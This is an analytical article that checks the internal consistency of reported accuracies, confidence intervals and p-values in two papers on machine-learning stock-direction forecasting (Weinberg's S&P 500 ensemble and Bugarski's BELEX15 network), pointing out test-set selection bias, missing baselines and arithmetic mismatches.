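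The check works best on short tests with precisely reported scores. A percentage with two decimals can take 10,001 values, and a 286-day test can produce only 287 of them, so a random figure has about a 3% chance of passing. With only one decimal, every figure passes once the test reaches 1,000 days. Averages over several training runs don't have to correspond to a whole number of correct days.

*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) extends the idea to 20 measures, including precision and recall. The method searches for counts of correct "up" and "down" forecasts that reproduce every printed score after rounding. If there are none, either the scores or the reader's assumptions about the test are wrong.

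The free software package *mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023) does the search. In one of its examples, with 100 positive and 1,000 negative cases, changing the accuracy from 84.64% to 84.74% makes it incompatible with the other scores. Kovács and Fazekas had earlier used such checks on more than 100 papers about finding blood vessels in retinal images, and found in almost all of them an evaluation flaw that biased the rankings.

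### The days behind a 60.14% accuracy

In a December 2025 preprint, Weinberg trained five kinds of model on each of seven market series, including the S&P 500, the VIX and a fund of small US companies. A majority vote of the best seven of these 35 models predicted the S&P 500's direction with 60.14% accuracy on 286 days. The best single model, an LSTM trained on VIX data, scored 57.04%. Weinberg calls the 3.10-point gain statistically significant (p < 0.05).

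The ensemble's score corresponds to 172 correct days out of 286, but no whole number of correct days out of 286 gives the LSTM's score. It would have scored 56.99% with 163 correct days and 57.34% with 164. The counts for other test lengths are as follows.

| Model | Reported accuracy | Count that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of seven | 60.14% | 172 of 286 |
| LSTM, VIX data | 57.04% | 166 of 291 |
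| Decision Transformer, VIX data | 56.99% | 163 of 286 |
| Random forest, small companies | 55.07% | 163 of 296 |
| Decision Transformer, S&P 500 data | 53.85% | 154 of 286 |
| LSTM, S&P 500 data | 52.92% | 154 of 291 |

The accuracies Weinberg lists for all four LSTMs fit 291 days, those for both Decision Transformers fit 286, and those for the random forest and two logistic regressions fit 296. This agreement is stronger evidence than a single match, since a reader who tries every length from 286 to 302 days has about a 40% chance of finding a fit for a random figure. The Decision Transformers have five fewer forecasts than the LSTMs because they use ten days of inputs instead of five.

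The different test lengths affect comparisons between models. The two S&P 500 models in the table were each right on 154 days. On the 286 days they probably share, the Decision Transformer could have been right on zero to five more days than the other model. Equal test lengths would imply a lead of nearly three days.

### The interval and the missing baseline

Weinberg gives a 95% Wilson interval of 56.84% to 63.44% for the ensemble and describes it as "comfortably exceeding" the best single model's 57.04%. But the interval starts below 57.04%, and it is too narrow. For 172 correct days out of 286, the 95% Wilson interval is 54.4% to 65.6%. Getting an interval as narrow as the reported one would take about 850 test days, or a confidence level of about 75%.

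The paper's other intervals make the mistake easy to spot. For 127 calm days, Weinberg reports 49.2% to 65.4%, a width of 16.2 points. Since width shrinks with the square root of the number of days, the interval for 286 days should be about 11 points wide, not 6.6.

Weinberg compares the ensemble with a coin toss but not with always forecasting a rise. The data end in December 2023, so the last 286 trading days are the 250 days of 2023 and the final 36 of 2022. According to Crestmont Research's *Stock Yo Yo*, the S&P 500 rose on 54.8% of days in 2023 and 43.0% in 2022. Jakobsen (2023), in *The Days That Moved the US Market in 2023*, counted 132 rises and 113 falls by late December, which means the index rose on 53.9% of those days. If the last 36 days of 2022 were typical of that year, Crestmont's figures imply that always forecasting a rise would have been right about 53.3% of the time over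 the whole test.

That is just below the ensemble's Wilson interval, so there would be some evidence that the ensemble has skill if it had been the only model tried. The two single models trained on S&P 500 data scored about the same as the always-up rule.

### Whether the paired test can be right

The LSTM's five extra forecasts are probably its earliest. If so, it was right on 161 to 166 of the ensemble's 286 days, depending on how many of those five it got right, and the ensemble was right on 6 to 11 more days. If the LSTM was as accurate on the shared days as it was overall, the difference is about nine days.

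A nine-day lead is significant only if there were few discordant days, meaning days when only one of the models was right. Weinberg gives the uncorrected form of McNemar's test, whose statistic must exceed 3.84 for a p-value below 0.05.

| Ensemble's lead | Most discordant days for p < 0.05, uncorrected test | Most discordant days for p < 0.05, exact test |
|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 8 | 6 |
| 9 days | 21 | 17 |
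| 11 days | 31 | 25 |

A lead of nine correct forecasts would be statistically significant only if the ensemble and the LSTM disagreed on at most 21 of the 286 days, about 7%. If each model's forecasts were evenly split between rises and falls, the correlation between the two sets would have to be at least 0.85. Weinberg reports correlations of 0.35 to 0.61 between individual models and an average of 0.42 among the best nine.

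The LSTM is one of the seven voters, so it should agree with the ensemble more often than with another single model. If all seven had correlations of 0.42 with one another, each would disagree with the majority on about 18% of days, or roughly 50 days, under a bell-curve model of their votes. A nine-day lead would then have a p-value of about 0.2. The reported significance is possible only if the LSTM agreed with the ensemble unusually often, and the number of days on which the two disagreed would show whether it did.

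Another p-value has the same problem. Weinberg reports that an ensemble of Decision Transformers, which scored 54.55% (156 correct days), was significantly worse than the LSTM (p = 0.03). Even if the ensemble trailed by ten days, the largest possible deficit, a p-value of 0.03 would require at most 22 discordant days. The correlation of 0.38 between the LSTM and the Decision Transformer trained on VIX data implies about 89 discordant days for that pair.

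It is also unclear whether the two models forecast the same thing. Weinberg defines the task as predicting the S&P 500's direction, but later writes that three of the top four models "predict VIX rather than direct price movements". If the LSTM predicted the VIX, the 3.10-point gain is the difference between accuracies on two different series. The votes would also be hard to combine, because the VIX usually falls when the S&P 500 rises.

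The reported correlations suggest that the models used VIX data to predict the S&P 500 rather than the VIX itself. Forecasts from the LSTMs trained on VIX and S&P 500 data had a correlation of +0.61. If each LSTM had predicted its own series, the correlation should have been negative, because the VIX and the S&P 500 usually move in opposite directions.

Precision and recall offer another check, because together with accuracy they determine how often the predicted series rose:

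share of rises = (1 − accuracy)/(1 + recall/precision − 2 × recall).

For the ensemble in the running example, this calculation gives the correct 53.4%. For Weinberg's LSTMs, it gives 155.3 rises in 291 days with VIX data and 151.4 with S&P 500 data. Both numbers should be whole, and they should match if the models predicted the same series on the same days. None of the nine sets of accuracy, precision and recall in Weinberg's table fits whole numbers of days at the test lengths above. The scores may contain errors or come from different calculations, so we cannot use them to determine which series the models predicted.

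### Where the best seven models came from

Weinberg removed every model with an accuracy below 52% and combined the best seven of the remaining nine. Weinberg describes choosing models "by validation accuracy", but the data have only a training period (the first 70%) and a test period (the last 30%). The accuracies in the table of selected models are all consistent with test-period lengths, and the nine models that passed are the ones above 52% in that table. Weinberg therefore almost certainly chose the ensemble's members by their test scores.

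Choosing models this way can make an ensemble look accurate even when its models have no skill. Suppose 35 models predict at random for 286 days, each with a 50% chance of being right, and a researcher picks the seven with the best scores. Those seven average about 54%. Their errors are independent, so a majority vote corrects many of them and scores about 58.7% on the same days. On new days, the vote would average 50%. The effect is smaller when models make similar mistakes. With a correlation of 0.42 between their results, the vote would average about 54% on the selection days.

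The 35 models' scores spread about as widely as coin tosses would. If none of the models had skill, about nine would pass a 52% filter, and nine did. Weinberg also notes that 26 models would pass a 50% filter, more than the 17 or so expected from coin tosses. That could reflect a little skill, or a tendency to forecast rises in a rising market.

Weinberg appears to have chosen the 52% cutoff on the test days as well. The paper compares the ensemble's accuracy at three cutoffs: 53.8% with a cutoff of 50%, 60.14% with 52%, and 57.1% with 55%. It calls the 52% cutoff optimal and uses the 60.14% accuracy as its headline result. The results table also lists ten ways of combining models. A correction for multiple tries would have to cover the cutoffs and combinations as well as the 35 single models.

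The selection also weakens Weinberg's conclusion that using different kinds of model matters more than using different data. In the abstract, Weinberg attributes the 60.14% to different algorithms trained on the same data. But the seven highest-scoring models come from three data series, so the ensemble varied in both algorithm and data.

### A p-value of 0.04 for four or five days

Some inputs came from a small quantum circuit simulated on an ordinary computer. Weinberg retrained six models without these inputs to measure their effect. The largest gain was for the LSTM with VIX data, whose accuracy was 55.54% without the inputs and 57.04% with them (p = 0.04).

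On 291 days, a 1.5-point gain amounts to between four and five extra days forecast correctly. The lowest possible p-value from the exact McNemar test is 0.125 for a four-day gain and 0.0625 for a five-day gain. The uncorrected McNemar test can give lower p-values, but none that rounds to 0.04. Its lowest is 0.046 for a four-day gain, and its two lowest for a five-day gain are 0.025 and 0.059.

The lower accuracy, 55.54%, is also puzzling, because no whole number of correct forecasts over 280 to 302 days gives that percentage. It could be an average of several training runs, in which case the reported p-value may come from some other test, which Weinberg does not describe. Even if the p-value of 0.04 is correct, it is the smallest of six, and a Bonferroni correction would require about 0.008 or lower.

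### Rows that do not add up

A table of results by market volatility gives the number of days in each group, so readers can recover the ensemble's correct days.

| VIX level | Days | Reported accuracy | Days right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15 | 127 | 57.48% | 73 |
| 15 to 25 | 109 | 59.63% | 65 |
| 25 to 35 | 39 | 66.67% | 26 |
| 35 or above | 11 | 54.55% | 6 |
| Total | 286 | | 170 |

The total is two days short of the headline's 172. Two days hardly change the accuracy, but the same forecasts cannot produce both totals.

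The bigger problem is in the last row, which covers 11 test days with a VIX of 35 or more. Weinberg attributes the poor result there to events such as the COVID-19 crash and banking crises, but neither can account for those days. The crash was in early 2020, during the training period. The VIX's highest level in 2023 was 26.52 on March 13, according to ConvexTrade's *VIX Index in 2023*, and Cboe's *Index Insights* links that quarter's peak to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. All 11 days would therefore have to fall in the last 36 trading days of 2022, and the VIX began 2023 at 22.90.

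A reader can find other slips with simple arithmetic. The table gives the nine selected models' average accuracy as 54.68%, but the correct average is 54.39%. The abstract reports a Sharpe ratio of 1.2 for trading only when at least six of the seven models agree, but the discussion gives the same ratio for trading when at least four agree. At least four of seven votes always fall on the same side, so the second rule would trade every day.

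Weinberg calculates that the ensemble would lose money after costs, but understates its earnings by using the market's average daily return of 0.04% as the size of a typical move. That average is smaller than a typical move because rises and falls cancel out. If the average absolute move is 0.8%, a model with 60.14% accuracy would earn about 0.16% a day before costs, 20 times Weinberg's figure.

### What the checks leave open

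These checks reveal gaps in the evidence, but they cannot show that the ensemble has no skill. A model could be right 60% of the time even if its author miscalculated an interval. Some mismatches may have harmless explanations, such as typing errors or scores averaged over several runs.

Weinberg acknowledges much of the selection problem, warning that repeated experiments may have fitted the design to the data and that readers should interpret the 60.14% in light of selection bias because it comes from the best ensemble from 35 models. Weinberg also notes that the data cover only 2020 to 2023, and promises to release the code and data.

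With the daily forecasts, a reader could count the days on which only one model was right and rerun the paired test in minutes. Removing the selection bias requires new data. More than 700 trading days passed between the end of 2023 and early December 2026. If the ensemble's true accuracy is 60%, scoring it unchanged on those days would have about a four-in-five chance of distinguishing it from a fixed benchmark of 55%. Confirming a true 3.1-point lead over the LSTM would take almost six years if the two models disagreed on 18% of days.

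### A 71.39% accuracy in Belgrade

*Predicting BELEX15 Stock Index Movements Using Artificial Neural Networks* (Bugarski, 2025) reports 71.39% accuracy for next-day forecasts of the Belgrade Stock Exchange's main index. Its neural network used 11 indicators computed from past prices and trading volumes. The data cover 4,845 trading days from 2006 to 2024, with about 15% set aside for testing.

Luck in the choice of test days cannot explain the 71.39% score. If the network was right on 519 of 727 days, the Wilson interval is 68.0% to 74.6%, while the index rose or stayed the same on only 51.2% of all days. The whole-number check is less useful here because Bugarski gives only an approximate test size and mentions repeated splits. A score of 71.39% matches a whole number of correct days out of 727, but the 70.60% reported for two other versions does not.

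Trying many settings explains little of the score. Bugarski tested 310 combinations on a random fifth of the data, ranked them by their average accuracy on training, validation and test days, and trained the best three on the full data. Bugarski then picked the one with the highest test accuracy. Choosing by test accuracy is poor practice, but the chosen version also had the highest validation accuracy, and the three test scores were within 0.8 points of one another.

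The random split is a more serious weakness. Bugarski assigned days to training, validation and testing at random, so the network could learn from later days which direction was common around a test day. In 2008, for example, the index fell on 65.4% of days. By Bugarski's yearly counts, a forecaster who knew each year's more common direction in advance would be right 53.1% of the time. That knowledge would add only about two points, though knowing about shorter runs of rises or falls could add more.

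The missing persistence baseline may matter more. In a thinly traded market, some shares do not trade until a day or more after news arrives, so an index can keep moving in the same direction. If successive daily returns had a correlation of 0.3, the arcsine formula implies that predicting a repeat of the latest direction would be right about 60% of the time. But an accuracy of 71.39% would require a correlation of 0.62 between forecasts and returns. The forecasts would then explain 39% of the variation in daily returns, far more than careful studies of larger markets find.

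Bugarski also rebuilt a network that had scored 75.74% on an Istanbul index in a 2011 study. It scored 47.80% in Belgrade, less than always forecasting "up or unchanged" would have scored. The comparison favors the new network because Bugarski tuned its settings for this market, while the rebuilt one apparently kept its original settings. Even so, a gap of almost 24 points between two simple networks with similar inputs is a reason to check the code and data for errors.

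A better test would be to train the network on data up to 2020 and score it on the 1,000 days from 2021 to 2024. The index rose or stayed the same on 550 of those days, so predicting that outcome every day would be right 55.0% of the time. The network would have to beat both that figure and the persistence forecast's accuracy on the same days.
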